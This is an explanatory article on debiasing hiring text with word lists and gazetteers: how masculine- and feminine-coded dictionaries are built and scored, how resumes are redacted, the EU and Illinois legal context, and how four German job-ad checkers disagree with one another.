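# Removing Bias Signals from Job Ads and Resumes with Word Lists and Gazetteers

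## Bias signals in hiring text and the case for removing them by rule

A *bias signal* is any piece of text from which a reader or a program can infer something about a person's group, such as gender, ethnicity or age, or about which group an employer has in mind for a job. Rule-based removal reduces these signals in job advertisements and resumes. An employer, or a company that sells it software, keeps a fixed list of words, phrases and names, and a program flags, replaces or deletes any matches in each text. A list of words sorted into categories, such as masculine-coded and feminine-coded, is a *dictionary* or word list. A list of named things, such as first names, towns, colleges and clubs, is a *gazetteer*.

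Employers who use these tools hope that removing bias signals will narrow the gaps between groups in who applies, who gets an interview and who gets the job. That may happen, but a gap may also shrink in one place and grow in another, so the evidence on these tools takes some care to interpret.

### From advertisement to offer

An employer posts a job advertisement, and some of the people who see it apply. A recruiter or software then screens the applications and picks a shortlist. The employer interviews the people on the shortlist and makes an offer to one or more of them.

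Job seekers read the ad, so changing its wording can affect who applies. Recruiters and screening software read the resume, so *redaction* (deleting or masking parts of it) can affect who gets an interview. Interviewers can usually see what the software masked once they meet the candidate. Neither edit directly affects the job offer, so any effect on who gets hired has to last through the steps in between.

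### Explicit signals, coded wording and proxies

The most obvious signals include a stated sex ("waitress wanted") or a pronoun in a job ad, and a first name at the top of a resume. A short list is enough to find many of these, and the reader loses nothing when a pronoun is deleted.

Coded wording is less direct. *Agentic* words describe independence and achievement, which people stereotype as masculine, and *communal* words describe care and cooperation, which people stereotype as feminine. Hu, Alshehabi Al-Ani and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*, give "ambitious" and "considerate" as examples, though either word can describe anyone. Ads can also signal age indirectly by asking for a "digital native", meaning someone who grew up with computers.

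A *proxy* is a feature other than gender, ethnicity or age that correlates with one of them. A degree from a women's college is a near-perfect proxy for gender. Hobbies, club memberships and postcodes are weaker and less consistent proxies. A postcode, for example, reveals much more about a person's likely ethnicity in a segregated city than in a mixed town. Proxies can also carry information that a recruiter can legitimately use, such as where an applicant went to college.

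For *BIAS Word inventory for work and employment diversity, (in)equality and inclusivity* (2022), Konnikov, Denier and colleagues drew a random sample of 160 job ads from a database of about 26 million British and Canadian postings. Four researchers who study inequality at work each read 40 ads and marked every bias cue they could find. They found explicit cues, such as pronouns and the names of ethnic groups, as well as agentic and communal traits and a large set of cues about the workplace itself. The inventory includes phrases like "long hours" and "frequent trips" because earlier research had linked such demands to the exclusion of women from male-dominated fields. It also includes "soft skills" because studies in Canada had found that employers' ideas of soft skills can shut out immigrants.

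These workplace cues are a problem for any tool that works by deletion. "Frequent trips" may well put off a parent of small children, but the job does involve frequent travel, and deleting the phrase would only hide that from a parent who needs to know it.

Sorting even personality words takes judgement. The first version of the inventory lists words beginning with "accura-" as feminine and "detail" as masculine, although employers asking for accuracy or for attention to detail want much the same thing. It also lists the stem "engag-" as masculine but "engaged" as neutral. Konnikov and colleagues meant their inventory to supplement older ones, including the widely used list Danielle Gaucher and colleagues published in 2011. They relied on expert readers, whereas earlier researchers had mostly relied on the public's impressions of each word, and the two approaches can give different results.

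*Neutralising* a coded word means swapping it for one that is supposed to carry the same content without the group association, but Hu and colleagues point out that such a word doesn't always exist. An ad for a job that really does call for ambition, for example, may have no neutral way to ask for it. They instead leave some masculine words in place and add feminine ones until the two sides balance. Each ad gets a score, a weighted sum of its coded words, and they look for the smallest change in word counts that brings the score to zero. They state openly that this assumes a feminine word can cancel out a masculine one. Adjusting the score can't show whether job seekers read ads that way.

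### Working without sensitive attributes

A *sensitive attribute* is a recorded characteristic, such as gender, ethnicity or age, on which the law restricts discrimination. In many other methods for making hiring fairer, an analyst uses these records to compare outcomes for each group, then adjusts the process until the gap closes. A word list can be applied without these records because it needs only the text.

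Removing bias signals by rule is attractive because it doesn't require demographic records, which are often missing. Many application forms never ask about ethnicity. When a form does ask, some applicants decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer. Even with complete records, small employers may have too few applicants from a given group to draw reliable conclusions.

The data are also legally difficult to collect and use, especially in Europe. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only under particular exceptions. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, a 2023 law on equal pay for women and men, reflects this restriction. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 3 recognises discrimination based on a combination of sex and another ground, such as ethnicity, but places no extra obligation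 on employers to gather data on any ground other than sex. An employer can therefore comply without knowing how women from ethnic minorities fare. Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This makes the task easier for some employers, but they still have to obtain the data.

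A fixed list has other practical merits. It's cheap to run, and anyone can open it and see why the program flagged a word.

The drawback of a tool with no information about group membership is that its owner cannot check how it affects different groups. Suppose an employer deletes every name and pronoun from incoming resumes and has never asked applicants for their gender. The employer can count the deletions and report that the average ad now contains three coded words instead of nine, but it cannot find out whether more women got interviews, because it has no record of which applicants were women. The number of flagged words could fall by the same amount whether the gap in interviews closed, stayed the same or widened.

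The obvious remedy is to collect the attributes on a separate form, hide them from recruiters and use them only to calculate totals. This works, but it brings back much of the trouble that the employer avoided by using a word list.

### Disparate outcomes and the four-fifths rule

A *disparate outcome* is a difference between groups in the rate at which they apply, get interviews or get hired. If an employer receives applications from 200 men and 150 women and interviews 60 of the men and 30 of the women, the selection rate is 30% for men (60/200) and 20% for women (30/150). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.67.

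Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies set out in guidelines in 1978, a selection rate below four fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Four fifths of 30% is 24%, so in the example the employer would have had to interview at least 36 of the 150 women to meet the rule. The rule is a screen, and failing it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. When numbers are small, a single decision can also change the result. If ten men and ten women apply and five men get interviews, interviewing four women gives a ratio of 0.8, which passes, while interviewing three gives 0.6, which fails.

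A bigger problem for job ads is that the ratio counts only people who applied, so it leaves out anyone the ad put off. Suppose the same employer rewords its ad and 100 more women apply, while the number of male applicants and the 90 interview slots stay the same.

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Ratio of rates | Women's share of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewording | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 0.67 | 33% |
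| After rewording | 50 of 200 (25%) | 40 of 250 (16%) | 0.64 | 44% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is possible. More women get interviews and their share of the shortlist rises by a third, yet the employer does slightly worse on the four-fifths measure. If a study reports only one of these figures, the same rewording can look like a success or a failure, depending on which stage the researcher measured and whom the researcher counted at the start.

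### How a gap can move

Here, *displacement* means that a gap moves to other ads, other words or a later hiring stage without shrinking overall.

Rewording an ad can draw applicants away from other ads without increasing the total. Suppose 100 women each apply to one of two similar firms, and each firm gets 50 applications. If one firm rewords its ad and now gets 60, the other gets 40. The first firm can truthfully report a 20% rise in applications from women, although the total is still 100. A researcher who used the second firm as the comparison would overstate the effect even more, finding that the reworded ad drew 50% more women than the ordinary one. To rule this out, researchers have to look at the whole market, or at least at all of each job seeker's applications.

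Information about a sensitive attribute can also survive in words that the list doesn't contain. *Leakage* is the information that a reader or a program can still recover after redaction. Once a program has deleted the first name from a resume, "captain of the women's rowing team" still reveals the applicant's gender. If the gazetteer includes the rowing team, the resume may still show a career break at a telling age, or a run of jobs in an occupation that is nine-tenths female. Software may be better than people at recovering this information, because it can combine dozens of faint clues that nobody would think to list. Leakage also occurs in job ads, where, as Hu and colleagues observe, removing the explicitly gendered words leaves the agentic and communal ones.

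The gap can also come back later in the process. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and recruiters who can see names invite 30 men and 20 women to interview. Interviewers then make offers to ten of the men and five of the women. After the employer starts redacting resumes, 25 men and 25 women get interviews, but the interviewers can still see the candidates and again choose ten men and five women. The offer rate at interview has gone from 33% to 40% for men and from 25% to 20% for women, which cancels out the gain at screening. Something similar can happen with ads, even without prejudiced interviewers, if the employer deletes "frequent trips" and applicants withdraw when they hear about the travel.

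### The law in late 2026

European law now covers the wording of job ads. Article 5(3) of the Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to make vacancy notices and job titles gender-neutral and to recruit without discrimination, but it does not say how to judge neutrality. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, as the law firm Ogletree notes. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported that by 18 September only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so in full, and that the European Commission had opened no formal proceedings against the other 22. Poland and Estonia have adopted only the recruitment rules. According to the law firm Crowell's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, applicants elsewhere can probably already rely on Article 5(3) in court. The EU AI Act also classes software for recruitment and candidate selection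 as high-risk, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains, but the July 2026 amendments delayed the resulting duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, or to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against them in recruitment or hiring. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI for these purposes. The act defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A fixed word list arguably infers nothing, though screening software that reads the redacted resume may well do so. An employer can comply with the zip-code clause by deleting zip codes, but the clause about effects is harder to satisfy by deletion because it depends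 on what happens to each group, which an employer can't check directly without a record of applicants' groups.

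## How word lists and gazetteers are built and applied

Most job-ad checkers look for words that psychologists first linked with men and women in studies of personality and stereotypes. A developer who turns such a list into software must decide what counts as a match, whether repeats count and how much weight to give each word. Resume redaction tools match words in a similar way, but also use lists of names, hobbies and colleges.

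### Where the words come from

Sandra Bem, an American psychologist, published her sex-role inventory, a personality questionnaire, in 1974. She picked the masculine and feminine items by asking people which traits were desirable in a man or in a woman, so the items reflect the stereotypes of the time. The masculine items include "ambitious", "analytical" and "self-sufficient", and the feminine ones include "compassionate" and "warm".

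Employers rarely write some of the phrases among Bem's items, so searching job ads for them requires equivalents. *Responsible team players wanted* (2018), a study of soft skills in job ads, matches "does not use harsh language" with "polite", "assertive" with "confident", and "loves children" with "ability to work with children". These matches are loose, since a children's dentist, for example, must be able to work with children but may not love them.

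Gaucher, Friesen and Kay's *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011) combines trait words from Bem and later researchers with agentic and communal words from other published lists. The result is 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries. Many entries are stems that match any word beginning with them, so "compet-" matches "competitive", "competition" and "competent". The masculine list includes "ambitio-", "analy-", "decisive", "independen-" and "lead-", and the feminine list includes "commit-", "interpersonal", "respon-", "support-" and "understand-". A few entries, such as "greedy", "nag" and "whin-", can describe people but are unlikely to appear in a job ad.

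A developer who copies the list exactly will also copy its errors. The printed version spells "impulsive" as "implusive", so a program that loads it unaltered will never find the word. The list also contains both "dominant" and "domina-", as well as "interpersonal" and "interpersona-". A program that counts every matching entry will count "dominant" and "interpersonal" twice.

Gender Decoder, a free website by Kat Matfield, made this research usable by any recruiter. The word list in the University of Oregon's *What is Gender Decoder for Job Ads?* (2019) has 52 masculine and 50 feminine entries. Some of the extra entries are spelling variants, such as "co-operat-", but others are new, including "driven", "fearless", "fight", "collab-", "inclusive" and "enthusias-". A later remake, *Gender Decoder for tech job ads*, attributes the whole expanded list to the 2011 research, although none of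 those six additions appears in Gaucher and colleagues' appendix. The BIAS inventory by Konnikov and colleagues even lists "enthusias-" as masculine.

Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues compiled longer lists, with 192 words for agency and 184 for communion, the psychologists' names for the themes behind agentic and communal wording. They relied on expert judgement and on LIWC, a program that measures how much of a text falls into each of its word categories. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes these lists in a comparison of four checkers for German job ads. One of the checkers uses an unpublished dictionary of about 1,300 words.

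Another way to build a list is to ask the public to rate words. For the list in *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023), 175 online workers rated words on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. With a cut-off of 5 or more, 77 words count as masculine, but only 30 do if the rating must be above 5.5. Tightening the feminine cut-off from 3 to below 2.5 shrinks that list from 36 words to 8. Ratings make the choice of words more systematic, but someone still has to decide how strong an association must be for a word to go on the list.

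Konnikov and colleagues dropped any term that appeared fewer than 20 times in their database of postings. The first version of their inventory has seven lists, four about gender and three about diversity. Hu, Denier and colleagues, in *Language in job advertisements*, later arranged the material into six parts:

| Part of the inventory | Examples |
|---|---|
| Explicit gender references | "she", "his", "woman" |
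| Psychological cues | "caring" (feminine), "authoritative" (masculine) |
| Work roles | "social skills" (feminine), "pressure" (masculine) |
| Work and family | "parental leave" (feminine), "long work hours" (masculine) |
| Diversity policy | "Equal Opportunity Employer" |
| Diversity culture | "accessible", "empowering" |

The parts can conflict. In the first version, "empower" is both a masculine psychological cue and a sign of a pro-diversity culture, so a recruiter who deletes it makes the ad both less masculine and less welcoming. Hu, Denier and colleagues score each part separately, from 0 to 100, and also count words close in meaning to those on the list.

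### Finding the words in an ad

A program first splits the ad into *tokens*, usually single words, by cutting at spaces and punctuation. It can miss hyphenated words as a result. If it cuts "self-reliant" in two, neither half matches the entry "self-relian-". Gender Decoder's list has both "self-relian-" and "selfrelian-", which helps only if the program keeps the word whole. FührMINT, a German tool that the Technical University of Munich modelled on Gender Decoder, advises users to remove hyphens before pasting in an ad. Some of the ads that Mihaljević and colleagues collected had the opposite problem, with several words run together because spaces were missing.

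Next, the program has to recognise different forms of a word. *Stemming* reduces words to a shared beginning, while *lemmatising* looks up the dictionary form. English lists often store stems such as "lead-", and the program checks whether each token starts with one. That finds "leads", "leader" and "leadership" but misses "led", which a lemmatiser would turn into "lead". The program has to process the ad and the list in the same way, because a list of dictionary forms would miss most plurals and past tenses in an unprocessed ad.

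Stems also match unintended words. "Respon-" is meant to catch "responsive" and "responsible", but it also matches the heading "Responsibilities", which can add a point to an ad's feminine score. "Compet-" matches "competitive salary", and "depend-" matches "salary depending on experience". Monash University's *Application of GenderMag on SE job advertisements* gives the example of "analyst", which word-based tools treat as masculine. Every ad for a software analyst therefore scores as more masculine because of its job title, which the employer can hardly drop.

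Some of these errors are avoidable. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, can tell the adjective "kind" from the noun in "this kind of work". It won't help with "competitive", which is an adjective in both "competitive salary" and "competitive person". Hu and colleagues also filter out matches that aren't in an English dictionary, so that misspelled words don't count.

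The program then counts the matches, and the counting method can vary. FührMINT counts every occurrence, so an ad that repeats "cooperation" several times can be rated feminine despite containing almost as many different masculine words. Compono's *Gender Decoder for Job Ads*, a vendor's version of the tool, also counts repeats. In German, a single compound word can match both the feminine and masculine lists. "Pflegefachkraft" (nursing professional) contains the feminine stem "pflege" (care) and the masculine stem "kraft" (strength), although "-kraft" at the end of a job title just means a worker. FührMINT counts "Pflegehilfskraft" (nursing assistant) three times.

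### Turning counts into a verdict

Let *M* be the number of masculine matches in an ad, *F* the number of feminine matches and *N* the total number of words. Gender Decoder's verdict rests mainly on a tally of the two kinds of word:

*D* = *F* − *M*

A positive *D* means that the ad leans feminine, a negative *D* that it leans masculine, and zero that the two sides balance. Stafff, one of the German tools, put the same difference on a scale from 0 to 100. Mihaljević and colleagues worked out its rule from the code of its web page:

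score = 50 + 5 × (*F* − *M*), kept between 0 and 100

A long ad has more room for coded words than a short one, so differences in counts tend to grow with length. Gaucher and colleagues avoid this by calculating *word density*, the percentage of all the words in the ad that come from each list:

masculine density = 100 × *M* / *N*

feminine density = 100 × *F* / *N*

Separate masculine and feminine densities also distinguish an ad with no coded words from an ad with ten on each side, while the difference score *D* is zero for both. But the densities can depend on very few words. In a sample of 493 online ads, the averages were 0.83% masculine and 0.63% feminine, or fewer than two masculine words and just over one feminine word in a 200-word ad. Adding or deleting a single word could easily change which density is higher.

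BetterAds, another of the German tools, gives a word a weight of 1 or 2 depending on how strong the research behind it is. It calls words that put applicants off "push" words and words that attract them "pull" words. If *P* is the total weight of the pull words and *Q* that of the push words, the published formula is:

*x* = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, this score ranges from about 0.27 to 0.73. The tool shows a green light above 0.66, which under the formula would require almost five times as much pull weight as push weight. But when Mihaljević and colleagues tested BetterAds, its scores didn't follow the published formula, so users can't reproduce a score from the company's description.

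Tang and colleagues (2017) scored job ads for what they called "gender target" and "gender tone". As Hu and colleagues describe the approach, each gendered word has a weight that reflects how strongly it implies a gender, the weights add up over the whole text, and masculine and feminine words offset each other. In general form, with *n* for the number of times word *i* appears and *w* for its weight:

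score = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*n*ₖ

Here, masculine words have weights of one sign and feminine words have weights of the other. If every masculine word has a weight of −1 and every feminine word has a weight of 1, the score is the same as Gender Decoder's *D*. Otherwise, the score depends on where the weights come from.

### How Hu and colleagues weight the words

Hu and colleagues calculate two scores for each ad and then look for weights that reproduce them. Their scale runs the opposite way from *D*, with positive numbers for masculine ads. The size of the first score is the gap between the two counts divided by the larger count:

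|*S*₁| = |*M* − *F*| / max(*M*, *F*)

An ad with four masculine words and three feminine ones scores 0.25. An ad with no feminine words scores 1, the maximum, whether it has one masculine word or ten.

The second score uses a *word embedding*, which represents each word as a long list of numbers, or vector, so that words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Hu and colleagues average the vectors of all the words in the ad. They then measure how closely this average points in the same direction as each word on the two lists, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

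*S*₂ = average similarity to the masculine words − average similarity to the feminine words

This score can capture the overall tone of an ad that contains no listed words. It also reflects associations the embedding learned from its training text, including those between occupations and gender.

Next they divide each word list into strong and weak halves, according to how closely each word's vector lines up with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They combine *S*₁ and *S*₂ and use linear regression, a standard way of fitting weights to data, to predict the result from the number of words in each group. Across 100,000 job ads, this gave:

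score = −0.1439 + 0.1580 × strong masculine + 0.0073 × weak masculine − 0.1824 × strong feminine − 0.1440 × weak feminine

One weak feminine word has enough weight to offset about 20 weak masculine ones (0.1440/0.0073). Hu and colleagues think this may be because masculine words are so common in job ads. An ad with no coded words scores −0.1439, which counts as slightly feminine.

The fitted score has a reported correlation of 0.68 with the combined score it was meant to predict. This adds no evidence beyond the finding that the regression explains 46.5% of the variation, because 0.68 is the square root of 0.465. No job seeker rated the ads, so the weights show only how well word counts can reproduce another score that also comes from word lists.

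### One ad, two verdicts

Here is a short invented ad:

> As a data analyst, you will analyse sales figures, lead two projects a year and make independent decisions. You will also support colleagues in other teams and respond to their questions.

Five words match masculine entries in Gender Decoder's list ("analyst", "analyse", "lead", "independent" and "decisions"), and two match feminine entries ("support" and "respond"). The same seven words match the list by Gaucher and colleagues, which is part of Hu and colleagues' list. We assume here that all seven belong to the weak groups.

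| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in counts (negative is masculine) | 2 − 5 = −3 | Masculine |
| Hu and colleagues' weights (negative is feminine) | −0.1439 + (5 × 0.0073) − (2 × 0.1440) = −0.395 | Feminine |

The second verdict depends on the assumption that the five masculine words are weak. Moving one to the strong group raises the score by about 0.15, so the ad would be rated masculine if at least three of the five were strong. A word's group is determined by the embedding, and a recruiter could not easily check it.

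Word density wouldn't settle the matter, because it always leans the same way as Gender Decoder's difference. The ad has 29 words, so its densities are 17.2% masculine and 6.9% feminine, and dividing both counts by the same number doesn't change which is larger. The two methods' results can differ only in how far an ad leans or which of two ads leans further.

### Suggesting replacements

Some tools only report whether an ad is biased and leave the rewording to the recruiter. Others suggest replacements, which can come from a fixed table. The paired ads that Gaucher and colleagues wrote for their experiments contain ready-made swaps, such as "understand" for "analyze" in a line about property markets and "committed" for "determined". Some of the swaps change the job as well as the tone. The feminine version of the engineering ad lists working well in a team as a requirement, while the masculine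 version lists the ability to "perform individually in a competitive environment".

A program can also find a replacement by looking for a nearby word in an embedding. Mihaljević and colleagues give the example of a tool that offers "empower" in place of "strengthen". BetterAds' suggestions for "Elektroniker" (electronics technician) include "Funktechniker" (radio technician). The two words occur in similar contexts but describe different jobs, so someone who knows the job has to check each suggestion.

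German job titles need another kind of replacement, because most have a masculine and a feminine form and employers often use the masculine for everyone. *Gender-fair wording* names both genders or neither. For example, BetterAds suggests replacing "Kaufmann" (literally "merchant man") with "Kaufleute" (merchants). It also suggests replacing nouns with verbs, so "Teamfähigkeit" (capacity for teamwork) becomes "arbeitet gern im Team" (likes working in a team). This is based on research suggesting that people read nouns and adjectives as signs of a person's fixed nature, but verbs as descriptions of what the person does.

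### Rebalancing an ad

To rebalance an ad, Hu and colleagues' algorithm starts from the four original counts and looks for new ones that satisfy this equation, which sets the score to zero:

0.1580 × strong masculine + 0.0073 × weak masculine − 0.1824 × strong feminine − 0.1440 × weak feminine = 0.1439

Many combinations of counts would work, including some that would require rewriting the whole ad. To stay close to the original, the algorithm gives each count a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers, with the original count as its mean. A rate fitted to the 100,000 ads determines how widely the distribution spreads. For strong masculine words the rate is 0.362, so an original count of four gives a variance of 4/0.362, or about 11, and a standard deviation of about 3.3.

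The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. It draws a set of four counts at random from the four distributions.
2. It draws a second set close to the first, from among the combinations that satisfy the equation.
3. It gives each result a weight that corrects for the way these two steps distort the distribution.
4. After many draws, it takes the weighted average and rounds each count to a whole number.

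An ad with four strong masculine words, two weak masculine words and one weak feminine word would score 0.359. Adding two strong feminine words would lower the score to −0.006, while deleting two of the strong masculine words would lower it to 0.043. The recruiter could make either change, depending on which words the job needs.

In tests on the same 100,000 ads, the average distance from zero fell from 0.415 to 0.063, and more than 90% of the ads improved. Most of those that got worse had started close to zero. But Hu and colleagues measured the improvement with the same formula they had set the algorithm to bring to zero, so the result shows only that the sampling works.

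Under that formula, the data analyst ad scores −0.395 if all its coded words are weak, so the algorithm would recommend more masculine words or fewer feminine ones. A recruiter using Gender Decoder would do the reverse. The algorithm outputs only four numbers, so someone still has to choose the words and fit them into sentences.

### Redacting a resume

Resume software has to find and hide text that identifies the applicant's group while leaving the qualifications readable. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) removed one kind of signal after another from 709,000 resumes submitted to eight American IT firms.

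They removed names first. The firms' records included each applicant's name, so a program could search for that exact string and replace it with a deletion mark. *String matching* is fast and simple, but it misses nicknames and other people's names. It can also delete too much. If an applicant called Mark Baker has worked in a bakery, a careless program will delete the mention of that job along with his surname.

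To catch other names, Parasurama and Sedoc also used *named-entity recognition*, in which a language model labels the people, places and organisations in a text. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares this with fixed search patterns on 100 invented resumes. The patterns found 88.9% of the personal details and missed names that the program didn't know in advance, such as those of referees. The three designs that used named-entity recognition found all the details, and the fastest took about 13 milliseconds per resume. Real resumes are messier, and *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a resume sorter already in use, found that the sorter missed the whole name when it included a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace", until the developers fixed the fault.

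Emails, LinkedIn profiles and other links came next, since many contain the applicant's name. Their regular formats make them easier to find than names.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted 29 gendered words, including "she", "him", "women", "mother", "fraternity", "waitress" and "salesman". A general privacy tool can't be relied on for this step, because it is designed to hide identities and a pronoun doesn't identify anyone. In an example from *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymisation tools, Microsoft's Presidio left "she" and "her" in place in a sentence about the speaker's own pronouns. A short list also leaves gaps. The 29 words include "he" and "him" but not "his", and "waitress" but not "actress".

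Matching words against a list doesn't show whom a pronoun refers to. In "Assisted the director and managed her diary," "her" indicates the director's gender, not the applicant's. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) instead uses a language model instructed to mark only the applicant's own names and gender signals, leaving alone other people's and interests such as ballet. This is more precise than a list, but users can't check a list to see exactly why the program changed a word.

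Parasurama and Sedoc used Wikipedia's list of hobbies as a gazetteer. They had no gazetteer of colleges, and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college in Massachusetts, remained one of the words most predictive of gender. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a more thorough approach, in which researchers removed every applicant's college because a women's college can signal gender and a historically Black college can signal race. They also removed the college's location, since a small college town can identify the college.

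People disagree about whether to hide the college at all, because it is both a proxy and a qualification. The sorter in *Prioritize, Don't Decide* keeps affiliations by design.

### Deleting, masking and generalising

Once a program has found a signal, the simplest response is to delete it. Deletion can break sentences and remove facts that matter. "Waitress, Harbour Café, 2019–2021" becomes "Harbour Café, 2019–2021", and the reader no longer knows what the applicant did there.

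*Masking* replaces text with a placeholder. *JobResQA* (2026), a set of test questions about resumes, uses typed placeholders such as [UNIVERSITY], [COMPANY] and [NATIONALITY], so the reader can still see that the applicant has a degree. It leaves job titles and skills in place. *Redacting Personal Data* also keeps its placeholders consistent within a resume, so that a language model can still tell one person from another.

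Masking only some terms in a category can reveal the information the mask is meant to hide. If a gazetteer contains only women's colleges, every masked college is a women's college, so the mask is as strong a signal of gender as the college's name. To avoid this, the program has to mask all colleges, which removes useful information from every applicant's resume to hide a signal that few of them contain.

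*Generalising* replaces a specific term with a broader one. For example, "waitress" becomes "server", which removes the gender but keeps the experience. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) used rules to generalise German resumes. They changed "Beraterin", a female consultant, to "Berater", and replaced both "Kaufmann" (salesman) and "Kauffrau" (saleswoman) with "Kauf-mann/-frau". "Berater" is the masculine form, but the word doesn't reveal an applicant's gender as long as every resume uses it.

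Generalising usually preserves the most content, but it takes the most work because the list needs a suitable replacement for each word, whereas a deletion list needs only the words themselves. Colleges are particularly hard to generalise. Replacing a college's name with "a selective liberal arts college" keeps more information than replacing it with [UNIVERSITY], but someone has to sort thousands of colleges into categories, and the smaller the category, the easier it is to guess the college.

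### A women's club at a women's college

Take an invented line from the resume of an applicant for a programming job:

> Founder, Women's Coding Club, Wellesley College: taught Python to 40 girls and raised $8,000 from alumnae.

| List | What it catches | What the employer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's name, emails and links | Nothing | Nothing |
| Parasurama and Sedoc's gendered words | "Women's" and "girls" | That the pupils were children |
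| Hobbies | "Coding", if the list includes it | The subject of the club |
| Colleges | "Wellesley College" | Where the applicant studied |

The gendered-word list contains "women" and "womens", so whether it matches "Women's" depends on the tokeniser. The word matches if the tokeniser splits it at the apostrophe or drops the apostrophe, but not if the tokeniser keeps "women's" as a single token.

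Once the words on all four lists are deleted, the line reads "Founder, Club: taught Python to 40 and raised $8,000 from alumnae." The employer no longer sees "coding", the most relevant word, but still sees "alumnae", which means female graduates and isn't among the 29 gendered words. A reader who notices it can guess the applicant's gender almost as easily as before.

A gazetteer of clubs could catch the club's full name, but deleting it would also remove the reference to coding. Generalising the wording gives a better result: "Founder, student coding club, [UNIVERSITY]: taught Python to 40 children and raised $8,000 from graduates." This hides the explicit gender signals and keeps nearly everything a programming employer would want to know, apart from the college. But it works only if someone has thought to list "alumnae" and has written a suitable entry for the club, and students can start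 new clubs faster than anyone can add them to a gazetteer.

### Lists learned from labelled data

Bem's and Gaucher's lists came from judgements about words, so compiling them required no records of real applicants. Other lists come from data, and their makers need to know who belongs to which group, at least while building the lists.

After removing names, gendered words and hobbies from resumes, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a model to predict each applicant's self-reported gender from the remaining text. They ranked the remaining words by how much they contributed to the predictions and deleted them in batches, from the top 100 up to the top 40,000. Deleting the last batches hid gender almost completely but made the resumes useless for screening. A program can apply such a ranking to a new resume without knowing the applicant's gender.

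A gazetteer can also be built from resumes. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) describes a table of schools and workplaces drawn from donated resumes. The table groups them by job sector and by a sensitive value such as "Woman" or "Muslim", and includes a group only if at least five resumes in the sector share that value. Textio, a company that sells writing software, scores job ads from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) by comparing them with similar ads for which it knows the applicants' demographics.

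Such a list appeals to employers because somebody else has already handled the sensitive data. But its word associations come from the people in the original data, and a word associated with women among applicants to American IT firms may not indicate gender among nurses in Leeds. To check, the employer would need a new set of resumes labeled with the applicants' genders.

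## Tests of whether the tools find what they look for

A checker that flags "competitive" in a job ad as masculine can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different test. The ad may be offering a "competitive salary", which uses the word in a different sense. Someone has to read the flagged words in context to find this error. Readers may not associate the word with men, in which case it doesn't belong on the list. This can be tested by asking people to rate the word. Or readers may make the association and women may apply anyway, which can be tested by counting who applies. Tests of the software itself mostly concern the first kind of error.

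### Four checkers, the same ads

Mihaljević and colleagues ran FührMINT, BetterAds, Stafff and a fourth German checker, 100W, on the same job ads. They collected 160,246 ads in late 2020 from the Federal Employment Agency's job portal, Google Jobs and an apprenticeship site, and entered their full text without the job titles. Stafff went off the market before they had run the Google Jobs ads through it, so comparisons of all four tools use only the 86,132 ads from the other two sources.

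| Tool | Rated feminine | Rated masculine | Rated neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FührMINT | 72.1% | 17.3% | 10.6% |
| BetterAds | 13.5% | 78.7% | 7.8% |
| 100W | 15.7% | 82.1% | 2.2% |
| Stafff (86,132 ads) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 22.2% |

All four tools gave the same verdict on 11.6% of ads, and at least three did so on 55.3%. BetterAds and 100W agreed on over 70% of ads, but random verdicts in the same proportions would agree on about 69%, because each tool rates about 82% of the smaller set masculine. FührMINT and Stafff agreed on less than 43%, compared with about 34% expected by chance.

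Verdicts depend on each tool's cutoffs, so Mihaljević and colleagues also compared rankings. They drew 1,000 pairs of ads, recorded which ad in each pair each tool scored as more feminine, and repeated this ten times. FührMINT and 100W ordered 63% of the pairs the same way, even though their verdicts look nearly opposite. Agreement was 58% for 100W and BetterAds, 50% for Stafff and BetterAds, and about 26% for all four tools together. Random ordering would give 50% for two tools and 12.5% for four, or somewhat less allowing for tied scores, so the tools seem to measure something in common, but only to a small extent.

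The four tools' vocabularies overlap even less. After the flagged words are reduced to dictionary forms, all four tools classify only 40 the same way, as masculine or feminine. Most of these are adjectives, such as "freundlich" (friendly) and "analytisch" (analytical). Some other words get opposite classifications. "Teamfähigkeit" (the ability to work in a team) is among the five most common feminine words for FührMINT and 100W but among the five most common masculine words for BetterAds, probably because BetterAds treats "Fähigkeit" (ability) as masculine. "Selbstvertrauen" (self-confidence) is feminine in FührMINT and masculine in BetterAds and 100W. However German readers perceive these words, some of the tools must be misclassifying them.

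### Where the differences come from

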